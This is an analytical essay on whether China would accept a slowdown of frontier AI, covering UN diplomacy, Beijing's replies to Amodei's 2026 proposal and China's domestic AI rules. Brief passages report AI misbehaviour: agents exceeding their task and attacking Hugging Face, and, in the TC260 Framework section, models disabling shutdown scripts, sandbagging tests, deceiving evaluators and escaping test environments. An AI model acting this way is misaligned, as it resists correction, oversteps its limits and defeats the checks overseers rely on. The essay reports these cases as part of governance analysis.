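The United States gave the clearest rejection of a pause at the UN that week. Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, told the Council that AI's rapid progress was no reason to pause its development "or to constrain it with new global governance structures". A day earlier, Trump had told the General Assembly that his country would encourage AI, "not rein it in", and had rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it. He also said the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would stay ahead.

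This position predated that month's proposals. Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that in the Council's debate of September 2025, Kratsios rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The Biden administration had been friendlier to the UN. Its delegate told the Council in 2023 that Washington welcomed continued discussion there on how to manage AI, though he also said, in a remark China almost certainly noticed, that no country should use it to censor or repress people.

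Kratsios still wanted the UN to help governments share good practice and build their own expertise, because "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." A supporter of a pause could accept that premise but conclude that governments should have time to understand the technology before companies make it much more powerful.

Washington explicitly rejected a pause at the Council and also opposed UN governance of AI. Beijing supported UN governance but, judging from the reports, gave no answer on a pause. The UN debates don't support the assumption of some American commentators that China would be the one to refuse. But China's support for UN governance means less than it seems to, because it is safe to support rules that the other leading power has promised to block. Beijing doesn't have to say what the rules should contain or whether a Chinese laboratory would obey them.

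China's preferred form of UN governance would also leave Beijing considerable control. Its diplomats ask for a framework based on broad consensus and, in the words of its position paper for the 2024 Assembly, "full respect for national policies and practices". Russia's delegate made a similar point more bluntly in September 2026, arguing that people must control AI and that each state should decide how. Under a consensus rule, any government can keep a limit on training out of the framework. China's support for the UN as the "main channel" is therefore compatible with either refusing a pause or accepting one it had helped to write.

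### A Chinese-led organisation

China has also set up an institution of its own, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It proposed the organisation in July 2025 and founded it in Shanghai a year later. Ma described it as a response to the Global South, meaning the developing countries, and hoped that it would work alongside the UN's Global Dialogue to spread the benefits of AI and narrow the AI divide. Fu called it the world's first intergovernmental organisation for AI. (That depends on what counts as one. France's delegate reminded the Council in 2025 that his country and Canada had launched the Global Partnership on AI in 2019, according to the United Nations.)

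To restrain frontier development, an organisation would need to detect large training runs, verify what laboratories told it and ensure that violations had consequences. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspectors who look for undeclared nuclear material and check what states declare, and it can report a state to the Security Council. Ma and Fu presented WAICO as a place for cooperation and claimed no such powers for it. Its members would presumably discuss training, standards and access to technology.

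WAICO membership is open, and Fu invited more countries to join. But even if WAICO had strong powers, they would bind only its members, and a limit on frontier models would have to cover the American laboratories. The Trump administration rejects governance even by the UN, so it is very unlikely to join a Chinese-led body in Shanghai. Without the United States, WAICO could restrain frontier development only by restraining China, and Beijing seems unlikely to have created it for that purpose.

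It could still be useful in a smaller way. If members agreed on how to test models or report accidents, Washington and Beijing could use those methods in a later agreement. For now, its stated purpose is to get more AI into more countries, which fits the adoption reading much better than the caution reading.

### Deliberate ambiguity

For the Lodz study, Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło collected Chinese-language texts of 794 speeches that Chinese diplomats gave at the UN in 2024 and 2025, and coded passages by theme. AI accounted for 322 of 8,451 coded segments, or 3.8 per cent. It appeared in the same segment as development 165 times, governance 121 times, security 54 times, and their category for hegemony and the West only seven times.

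They conclude that China presents AI mainly as a tool for development and as a subject for rules. Development is the largest theme in everything Chinese diplomats say at the UN, so we would expect it to be prominent in passages on AI too. It accounts for about a third of all segments and only slightly more, 40 per cent, of the overlaps with AI. Governance rises much more sharply, from under 8 per cent of all segments to 29 per cent of the overlaps, while security falls from 23 per cent to 13. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that Chinese diplomats talk about governance far more when they discuss AI than they do in general, and that they link AI to security less often than one would expect from their speeches overall.

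The study's main finding is that China deliberately uses "normative ambiguity". Its diplomats repeat terms such as fairness, inclusiveness and people-centred development without defining them, which lets many governments agree without committing China to any legal standard. They also leave out surveillance, data governance and enforcement.

Han's sentence shows that the pattern is real, but the counts can't establish that it is deliberate. Diplomats from most countries talk like this at the UN, and Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło did not compare China's speeches with other countries'. Their better evidence is that Chinese diplomats go into some detail on training courses and infrastructure but avoid the topics on which China would be most exposed. Ordinary diplomatic vagueness would affect every subject about equally.

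None of the study's seven themes separates loss of control from terrorism or cyberattacks, so the study can't show how often China raised loss of control. The count for hegemony also seems low, given that diplomats in the quoted passages repeatedly attack small circles and discriminatory barriers. The coders probably counted few overlaps because the speakers rarely name the country they mean.

If the ambiguity is deliberate, we can infer little from it about whether China would accept a pause. Beijing could cite a "people-centred approach" to justify either halting a dangerous training run or refusing to halt a useful one, and neither would contradict its speeches.

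### Speaking to the developing world

The audience explains much of this wording. Developing countries have most of the votes in the General Assembly, and many of them worry at least as much about being left out of AI as about AI getting out of control. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Council in September 2026 that they could not be reduced to "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". Chinese diplomats offer these countries what they ask for, which is training and a say in the rules. China also hopes to sell them its technology.

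A speech written for these listeners is weak evidence of China's view of frontier training. Few of them have laboratories that a pause would affect, and some might see a pause as another way for rich countries to keep their advantage. China's silence on a pause could mean that it opposes one, or that its diplomats thought raising the subject would win no votes.

That excuse is only partly convincing. Guterres and several leaders from developing countries were calling for coordinated action on AI's dangers, and Lula's attack on the race between companies shows that a big developing country could demand restraint in front of this audience. Fu or Han could have done the same and embarrassed Washington with little downside, since Trump had already refused. Neither did, which is mild evidence that Beijing was not eager for a slowdown.

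The speeches also don't settle whether China wants to lead. Trump boasted of an American lead, but China presents itself at the UN as a fellow developing country, so it would have had no reason to boast even if its laboratories had been ahead. The speeches fit the adoption reading best, but partly because China talks about development at the UN whatever the subject.

The speeches are more informative about what Beijing would demand in a negotiation. Chinese diplomats have kept complaining about exclusion through a change of ambassador, a change of American president and great progress in Chinese AI. If China agreed to a slowdown that came with tighter chip controls, it would be accepting what its diplomats have condemned most consistently, in front of the countries it wants to lead.

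## How Beijing answered the American slowdown proposals of 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a slowdown along with curbs of a kind Chinese diplomats had condemned for years. The Chinese replies are the most direct evidence so far of how Beijing treats a proposal to slow frontier AI. They are hard to interpret because Beijing could object to the slowdown, the curbs or both, and most of the replies were about the curbs.

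### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He was persuaded because AI systems were beginning to help build their successors and because OpenAI's agents had gone well beyond their assigned task and attacked Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he feared that within six to 12 months more capable agents could build lasting botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if companies spent the time on safety.

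Amodei proposed three steps, without asking anyone to stop training. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, so that they could check how it trains its models as well as how the finished models behave. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law made this difficult. Third, the United States and its allies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, which he expected to be much harder.

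His rivals backed him within days. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI supported the plan and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI also endorsed it, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would limit releases, a much weaker step than limiting training. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to the blogger Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

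The terms for China were harsher. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei urged Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. He also wanted stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation. AP's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes his warning that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world", but also reports his view that slowing down worldwide would require China's cooperation. Anthropic's paper on two scenarios for 2028 similarly urges the United States not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

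The curbs do have a function in the plan, as some simple arithmetic shows. Suppose American laboratories are six months ahead and Chinese ones keep to their present pace. If the Americans work at half speed, the Chinese draw level after 12 months. By then the Americans have done six months' worth of work, so they have gained six months of delay. Slowing more or less sharply changes the date on which China catches up, but the delay can never exceed the original lead. Amodei wants a year or two, so he needs either a longer lead or a China that slows down as well. The trouble is that curbs meant to lengthen the lead also make China less likely to cooperate. (If Chinese laboratories depend heavily on distilling American models, they would slow down somewhat whatever Beijing decided.)

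Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*.

Others also combined restraint with competition. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid capability growth and to prepare ways to verify what each side does. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* presents the same plan and also calls for extending the American lead, partly to buy time and partly to gain leverage in negotiations.

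In a July letter, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had urged the US government to develop ways to pace automated AI research through international coordination. Fortune (2026) reports that they wanted a way to verify a slowdown and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Equal rules would suit Beijing better than Amodei's terms, but the letter came from company staff, and no government had backed it.

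### The first replies

Global Times answered first, in an editorial on Sunday 13 September. *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026), in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, lists the three measures the editorial attacked, none of which is a slowdown: the ban on selling chips and chipmaking machines to China, the campaign against distillation, and tighter security to prevent the theft of model weights. The editorial accused Amodei of wanting to "strangle" Chinese AI first and negotiate a slower pace once the gap had grown. That summary is hostile but gets the order of his plan about right. The objection to better security is harder to defend, since any company would try to prevent the theft of its most valuable product.

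The newspaper also said that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development". It evidently accepted that this danger was real, or at least found it useful, and made it a reason to include China. The next day, Trump called the danger from AI a "hoax". Mint sees similarities between Beijing's response and Trump's. Neither government endorsed a slowdown, but only Trump's publicly dismissed the danger.

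Alberto attributes the editorial's best-known phrase, "Cold War playbook", to Xi. This is a serious mistake because it presents a tabloid's opinion as the position of the one man who could commit China to a slowdown.

On Monday, a Reuters reporter asked Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry, in a single question, about the calls for a slowdown and about Amodei's claim that a continued Chinese lead would endanger American security. Xinhua's Chinese-language report prints the whole question. Guo criticised people who spread 各种威胁叙事, "all kinds of threat narratives". Because the question included Amodei's claim, the phrase could easily refer to the claim that China is a threat.

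The official English version is blunter. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) translates the phrase as "fear-mongering" and omits the part of the question about a Chinese lead, saying only that Guo spoke after the heads of top laboratories had called for slowing AI down. Foreign readers would naturally conclude that he was dismissing fears about AI itself. As with Xi's speech to scientists in July, Beijing sounds less worried in English than in Chinese.

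China Daily's editorial the same day objected to who would write the rules under the proposal. According to The Straits Times, the editorial called the three executives' position a "coordinated play" and compared their plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. It added that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global". The editorial also called for China and the United States to cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", and pointed to the AI safety talks they had already planned.

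It is less certain that China's Commerce Ministry replied to Amodei. Stan writes that the ministry called his essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". But AP reports the ministry's criticisms as a response to an advisory from American security agencies that accused Chinese developers of distilling American models. The two reports may concern different remarks. But the advisory came out only a few days before the essay, so a response to one could easily be mistaken for a response to the other, and it is safer not to count the ministry as having replied to Amodei.

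### The second chance to answer

On 15 September Bloomberg asked the Foreign Ministry to explain its view of the slowdown more fully and to say how China assessed the risk of people using AI to make biological weapons. The Chinese news site Guancha published the reply. Guo said that the faster AI advanced, the more precisely governments had to regulate it and the more promptly they had to improve safeguards against loss of control. He cited the risk framework that Chinese officials had published the day before, and said that individual countries or companies could hardly find an effective solution alone.

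He neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown. His answer treats the speed of AI as something governments must keep up with, which suggests that he did not see slowing it down as the remedy. But if the ministry had wanted to rule out a slowdown, it could have done so in one sentence, and it had been given a second opportunity. A week later, when another reporter asked Guo about AI and the coming summit, he said that China had stated its position repeatedly, according to China Daily's *China calls for open, inclusive AI development for good* (2026).

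His remark about individual countries and companies was the closest he came to objecting to the plan itself. It applies to Amodei's first two steps, in which American companies and their counterparts in other democracies would set the standards before Beijing joined, but it would not apply to an agreement that China had helped write.

### How Chinese commentators understood the offer

Global Times also interviewed three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms policy, complained that Amodei accepted the need for Chinese cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it stood to gain from curbs on cheaper rivals. That is a reason to examine Amodei's case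 for the curbs closely, but it doesn't show that he is wrong about the danger.

The third researcher, Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics in Shenzhen, said that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe its technology as deciding national security and the future of civilisation. This helps explain why Chinese commentators treated an executive's essay almost as American policy, which it was not. Trump had refused a slowdown on Sunday, the day before the Foreign Ministry spoke, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

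Foreign analysts disagreed about how much room was left for an agreement. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia as saying China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. He thinks Beijing regards AI as a core part of its sovereignty and won't risk it after years spent narrowing the gap. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government. Both may be right, since Su was discussing the terms of a pause while Wagner was discussing the risks of AI.

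Speaking to AP, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation would consist of if Washington wants China's help with frontier safety but restricts its access to frontier computing power. Amodei would presumably answer that it would consist of limits both sides could verify. But Beijing would have to accept those limits on top of the chip controls, which some analysts already regard as a slowdown the United States has imposed on China alone.

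### The silence of the laboratory heads

The heads of rival American laboratories debated the proposal in public. Their Chinese counterparts hardly spoke, Reuters noted in a report on DeepSeek's UN invitation, published in The Straits Times. Bloomberg also noted, according to Mint, that senior Chinese AI executives had generally not advocated slowing down for safety.

The founders had reason to stay silent in September whether or not they agreed with Amodei. Agreeing publicly would have meant supporting a plan to cut off their own supply of chips, and disagreeing would have meant commenting on a diplomatic dispute days before a summit. Z.ai, for one, was also raising money to build its next models.

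But Reuters says the founders rarely talked about loss of control before September either, and at that time there was no American plan for them to avoid endorsing. That is better evidence that safety ranks low in their public priorities, although Zhipu, which has signed a safety pledge, is a partial exception. It is weaker evidence of their private views, because an executive can hardly advocate a slowdown in China without knowing how officials will take it. It is almost no evidence of the government's views.

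People lower down were more open to a slowdown. In passages that ChinaTalk translated, Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher who described a "cruel arms race" on his blog, wrote that if he worked more slowly, or even sabotaged his company's training, other companies would go on improving their models and make his skills obsolete anyway. In such a race, each side speeds up because it expects the other to, so someone who reasons like Liu should welcome a slowdown that binds everybody.

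Liu would not want Anthropic to lead it. He wrote that he trusted neither Anthropic nor OpenAI to supply the most advanced AI to everyone openly and cheaply, and he especially opposed Anthropic controlling it. Several Chinese outlets, including the state-owned Yicai, covered the post sympathetically. ChinaTalk found that online comments from China's technology community were overwhelmingly supportive, and some dismissed Amodei's warnings as tired alarmism. Commenters on a viral post are not a fair sample of Chinese engineers, but a Chinese founder who endorsed Amodei's plan would probably have annoyed some of his own staff as well as his investors.

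### Talks between the two governments

While the newspapers were attacking Amodei, the two governments were preparing to discuss the same risks. They had held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese protested American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. China was therefore complaining about restrictions before Amodei's essay, and the complaint did not stop Xi from agreeing with Biden six months later that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

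The next opportunity came with the Washington summit of 24 September 2026. Three days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said senior officials had agreed to further talks on AI safety. After the summit, the governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents.

A notification mechanism would let one government warn the other that, for example, an AI system had begun attacking computers across a border. The warning would make the victim less likely to mistake an accident for a deliberate attack. The mechanism would not limit anyone's training, so its main relevance to a slowdown is indirect. If each side learned to trust the other's reports of accidents, they could build on that trust when they came to verify limits. IFP wants to use the dialogue in a similar way.

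A month after the summit, Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, sounded encouraging. In Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), he said that the two countries had the capability and the responsibility to develop and govern AI well together and to keep it under human control. He wanted them to discuss rules and standards that could apply worldwide. He seemed slightly more willing to let the two leading powers start the work than his ministry had been in September, when it stressed the UN and doubted that individual countries could find a solution. But he spoke of developing AI as well as governing it, and said nothing about the pace of development.

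The follow-up has been disappointing. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on AI at the November APEC summit in Shenzhen, according to the South China Morning Post, as cited in Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" after meeting Xi that month, but Kanchwala calls the status of the dialogue and the incident mechanism unclear. Either government may have neglected the talks, so it would be wrong to blame Beijing alone.

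### The Hong Kong forum

By the beginning of December, Chinese experts had a newer American proposal to consider, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Published in November, it set out principles for AI legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Altman had also published an essay, and both men said their companies had slowed internal development in recent months. Altman said the slowdown had put his company at a real competitive disadvantage. Several senior Chinese figures responded at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong.

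Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee for AI strategy, told the forum that "Development is paramount." He argued that regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry and should concentrate on making AI trustworthy. Unlike the objections in the September editorials, his was to slowing down at all, so it would also apply to a proposal that treated China and the United States equally. Gao also hoped for cooperation with the Americans because it would speed up AI progress, which is nearly the opposite of Amodei's reason for wanting it.

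But he accepted restrictions on systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gao's exception could cover the self-training projects that Chinese companies are now paying for, because a system that trains its successor might well change the successor's goals. It could also cover almost nothing, if regulators acted only after a system had demonstrably rewritten its goals. He did not say, at least in the press reports, who would decide or what they would do.

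Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the session, warned that a developer might not know beforehand that its next model would break such a rule. If he is right, regulators can't restrict only the dangerous systems, because nobody can reliably identify them before training. They would have to either test models during training and be ready to stop, which Gao would presumably prefer, or slow development to keep some distance from the danger.

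Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said evidence and market forces, rather than powerful people with vested interests, should set the pace of AI. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation. He also called for mandatory incident reporting and wanted China and the United States to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents they must report. His request suggests the two governments had not settled those questions more than two months after announcing the mechanism.

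Regulating AI like aviation would allow more restraint than Gong may have intended. Aviation regulators certify a new aircraft before it carries passengers, and they sometimes ground a whole fleet. China's regulator was the first to ground Boeing's 737 MAX, in March 2019, after the plane's second fatal crash. AI rules modelled on aviation would therefore let regulators halt the use of a dangerous model, but they would not stop companies from designing the next one. The real disagreement between Gong and Amodei is about that design work.

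The speakers were scientists and policy experts, though Kanchwala's headline calls them "Chinese leaders", and nothing they said commits the government. Gao's view still matters more than a Global Times editorial because he sits on the advisory committee. The forum is the best evidence that influential people in China would oppose a slowdown even on fair terms.

### Slowing down, or slowing down behind

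The official replies in September suggest that Beijing was mainly rejecting a slowdown that would keep China behind. Global Times listed the curbs, China Daily complained about the closed club, and the Foreign Ministry objected to confrontation. None argued that training should continue at full speed whatever the terms.

These reasons are less informative than they look. A government that opposed every kind of slowdown would probably also have attacked the curbs, because that complaint wins sympathy abroad and avoids an argument about safety. If Beijing had been keen to slow down on equal terms, it could have said so, which would have embarrassed Washington. But a government about to negotiate has good reasons not to announce its terms ten days before a summit, so Beijing's failure to make a counter-offer is only mild evidence that it was not keen.

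Beijing also had no real offer to accept. Amodei could not lift the chip controls or promise that other American laboratories would slow down. If Guo had said yes on 14 September, China would have been agreeing to a plan that the American president had already turned down.

We can learn little from the refusal, as an illustration with made-up numbers shows. We start by treating the frontier, adoption and caution readings as equally likely and, for now, mutually exclusive. A China bent on the frontier would almost certainly reject Amodei's proposal, so we set its chance of refusal at 0.95. A China focused on adoption would want better models and more chips, so we use 0.90. Even a cautious China would probably refuse to let its rival widen the gap first, so we use 0.70. The updated probability of each reading is its chance of refusal divided by the sum of all three, which is 2.55. The second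 half of the table repeats the calculation for a proposal without the curbs, where the sum is 1.75.

| Illustration only | Frontier | Adoption | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before any reply | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Chance of rejecting Amodei's proposal | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Probability after that rejection | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Chance of rejecting a proposal without curbs | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
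| Probability after that rejection | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.11 |

Beijing's rejection of Amodei's proposal is weak evidence, since it lowers the probability of the caution reading only from 0.33 to 0.27. Beijing's response to a proposal without curbs would be more informative. The chance of acceptance would be 0.05 under the frontier reading, 0.40 under the adoption reading and 0.80 under the caution reading. Rejection would therefore lower the probability of the caution reading to 0.11 and make the frontier reading more likely than the other two combined. Acceptance would be even more informative, raising the probability of the caution reading to 0.64 and lowering that of the frontier reading to 0.04.

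The result depends mostly on the 0.70 probability that a truly cautious government would refuse the plan. Someone who believes such a government would accept the chip controls to avoid a catastrophe might put it at 0.40, which would lower the probability of the caution reading to 0.18. But 0.40 seems too low, because China could reject this plan in September and still negotiate a better one later. The calculation also overstates the evidence by treating the Chinese replies as a clear rejection, which the Foreign Ministry never quite gave.

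Gao's remarks in Hong Kong come closer than the September editorials to rejecting a slowdown without tighter chip controls, so they should be stronger evidence against the view that caution drives Chinese AI development. But he was giving his own opinion. To get an answer from the Chinese government, Washington would have to offer to slow American laboratories without tightening chip controls. Trump has refused to slow them, and Amodei wants tighter controls.

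## What China's own rules restrain

Beijing can restrain its own laboratories without an American offer, and the rules it has imposed on them are better evidence of its willingness to do so than its speeches. According to The News International, Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment points out that China has kept a register of algorithms since 2022. She thinks its regulators have shifted their focus this year from the content AI produces to what it does. A pause would instead limit how capable the models are.

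| Instrument | Date | Legal force | Trigger | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative-AI measures | In force 15 August 2023 | Binding rule of seven agencies | Offering a service to the public in mainland China | Warning, order to correct, suspension of the service; penalties under other laws |
| Labelling measures | In force 1 September 2025 | Binding rule of four agencies, plus a mandatory technical standard | Generating or spreading AI content online | Penalties under existing laws |
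| Amended Cybersecurity Law | In force 1 January 2026 | Statute | Operating a network | Fines of up to 10 million yuan for the worst security failures |
| Rules on human-like AI services | In force 15 July 2026 | Binding rule | Offering the public an AI that imitates a human personality | In the December 2025 draft, an order to correct, then suspension |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Published 14 September 2026 | None | None | None |

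The binding rules all apply to a service, to content or to a network. None is triggered by how much computing power a company has used or by how well its model does on a test of dangerous capabilities.

### Approval before release

The generative-AI measures require a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people to assess the service's security and file its algorithm with the internet regulator. Almost any general chatbot fits that description. In practice companies wait for approval, although the Chinese word for the procedure, 备案, suggests that they only have to notify the regulator.

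A TC260 technical document of February 2024 sets out how to test a model for this purpose. The company compiles at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks and tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. It also compiles at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those used in the test. The list of risks starts with subversion and separatism and goes on to discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of privacy. A harmless model could fail for talking freely about Tiananmen. The list does not include the risk that a model might deceive its developers or escape their control, so a model could pass and still be dangerous in the way that Andrew Yao fears.

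The measures also exempt companies and institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Development can therefore continue without a public release, as it did at Baidu in 2023. In June, while it was still waiting to open its ERNIE chatbot to the public, the company announced a stronger underlying model, ERNIE 3.5. Baidu lost users and probably income because of the wait.

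A Reuters report in The Standard reasonably treats the delays of 2023 as a sign that China can hold back products when officials think governance has fallen behind. But approvals came much faster once the rules were final. By the end of 2024, China had listed 302 services, 238 of them added that year.

The measures do affect training in one respect, by requiring companies to use data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and get consent where they use personal information. This can make training more expensive, but the requirements are the same for weak and strong models.

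### Labels, companions and a law in draft

The labelling measures have even less to do with frontier development, because a laboratory can comply with them after it has finished training a model. Companies must put a visible or audible label on AI-generated content that could mislead people, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users.

The rules on human-like services restrict companies more, because they forbid some products. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* still concludes that officials encourage AI companions in principle, within defined limits. The rules had an effect before they came into force. In July 2026, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba, two of China's largest AI companies, were going to disable customised human-like agents, a popular feature. The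 rules did not require them to give up the models behind it.

China's legislature added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law that promises support for research and computing power, as well as better ethical rules and risk monitoring. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* finds no new legal requirements in it. The same amendment raises fines for network security failures. These fines could apply to an AI company that neglected its servers, but they do not depend on how capable its models are. The newsletter also describes a standards body's guidelines for AI emergencies, which set out procedures for responding to incidents and mention frontier risks only briefly.

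Two other measures come closer to governing frontier AI. Officials have begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters would be the first of its kind in the world. Chinese law forbids companies to sell or provide products that fail a mandatory standard, so the standard could keep unsafe agents off the market. Since December 2023, institutions doing certain kinds of sensitive research have also needed approval from an ethics committee and then a second review by outside experts. This research includes developing highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety or health is at risk. The rule applies before release, but it was written for particular uses, and it is unclear whether it covers general-purpose models.

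In May 2026 Beijing said it was speeding up work on a general AI law. The State Council had first put such a law on its legislative agenda in 2023, and the published proposals have come mainly from scholars. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported on an updated expert draft in issue #20 in 2025 and covered expert drafts again in October 2026.

In August 2023, scholars led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law that would have required companies to get a permit to develop or offer any AI on a "negative list" of risky systems. If the legislature adopted that idea and listed frontier models, officials could block a training run before it began. Ministries that want growth from AI would have good reason to keep the list short or limit it to products.

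### Loss of control in the Framework, from 1.0 to 3.0

The binding rules do not address concerns about AI's capabilities, but TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework does, and more so with each edition. In the first edition, published in September 2024, TC260 listed uncontrollable AI last among the risks. According to Reuters, TC260 wrote that it could not rule out future AI acquiring resources, replicating itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, and so competing with humans for control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* already judged that edition's treatment of frontier risks "substantial".

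A year later, in version 2.0, TC260 added that AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence before it did these things. It also made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called this a "major leap" in a commentary on the internet regulator's website, according to China Daily. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), Carnegie researchers Sheehan and Singer see growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

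In version 3.0, TC260 treats some of this as a present problem rather than speculation about the future. Near the start of the catalogue, it lists gaining system permissions without authorisation, deceiving evaluators, hiding abilities and refusing instructions among the defects of models themselves. A box describes reported cases in which some models rewrote or disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, some performed worse on purpose once they detected a test, and some broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores. Full loss of human control remains among the secondary risks, which TC260 says "may" appear.

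The preface mentions recursive self-improvement. In the official English version, which MIRI quotes, it says that AI "has demonstrated a self-accelerating trend", and that whether its speed and direction will exceed human control "demands attention and vigilance". The claim that AI is already self-accelerating is remarkably strong for a Chinese standards committee, since the 2024 version only declined to rule such things out. But TC260 asks only for vigilance. It sets no limit on self-improvement, and none of its countermeasure headings concerns it.

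The principles help explain this restraint. TC260 makes promoting AI innovation the "first priority" and preventing risk the starting point and end goal of governance. It wants regulatory sandboxes, controlled settings where companies may try new products and make mistakes. It also proposes research on common rules for catastrophic risks, which suggests it thinks none exist yet. A slowdown would be hard to fit into this scheme unless officials first decided that a particular risk had become intolerable.

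### What TC260 wants companies to do

Most of the countermeasures in version 3.0 concern how people build and use agents. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary, summarises the appendix on agents. Each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs. A person should approve high-risk actions, and when an agent is retired, its operator should cancel its credentials and stop any processes still running. The commentary compares this with how a company manages staff. For example, an agent that books travel would have no access to the payroll, so anyone who hijacked it could do little damage there.

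Some of these measures would also help inside a laboratory, since an agent with few permissions is less likely to break out of a test. But a laboratory could apply all of them and still train its next model at full speed. Version 2.0 also contained a few measures for research. Sheehan and Singer note a recommendation to keep sensitive material out of the training data, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* mentions ways to return to an earlier version of a model. Leaving out data on weapons would make a model less capable in a dangerous field without slowing its progress elsewhere. This resembles the narrow limits that American and Chinese scientists have discussed.

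TC260 also grades risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The grade depends on the setting in which people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. Only intelligence is much help in grading a model that nobody outside the laboratory has used. To turn the grades into limits on training, regulators would have to give intelligence far more weight.

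TC260 also lists export controls among the risks in AI's infrastructure, because they can cut off chips, software and services. This is awkward for American negotiators, because a Chinese delegate could raise the American chip restrictions in a meeting on AI safety and claim they are relevant.

The Framework is not binding, but it may have more influence than that suggests. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng says that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they oversee AI products. The test document of February 2024 was also formally non-binding, but companies followed it because they needed the regulator's approval, and its requirements became the basis of a national standard the next year. TC260's warnings about deception and shutdown could become requirements in the same way if the regulator began asking for tests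 on these issues.

China isn't ready to test capable models for deception. The official plan combines companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). But an official from a technical centre under the internet regulator said in the same report that China still lacked routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Deception is harder to test for than any of these.

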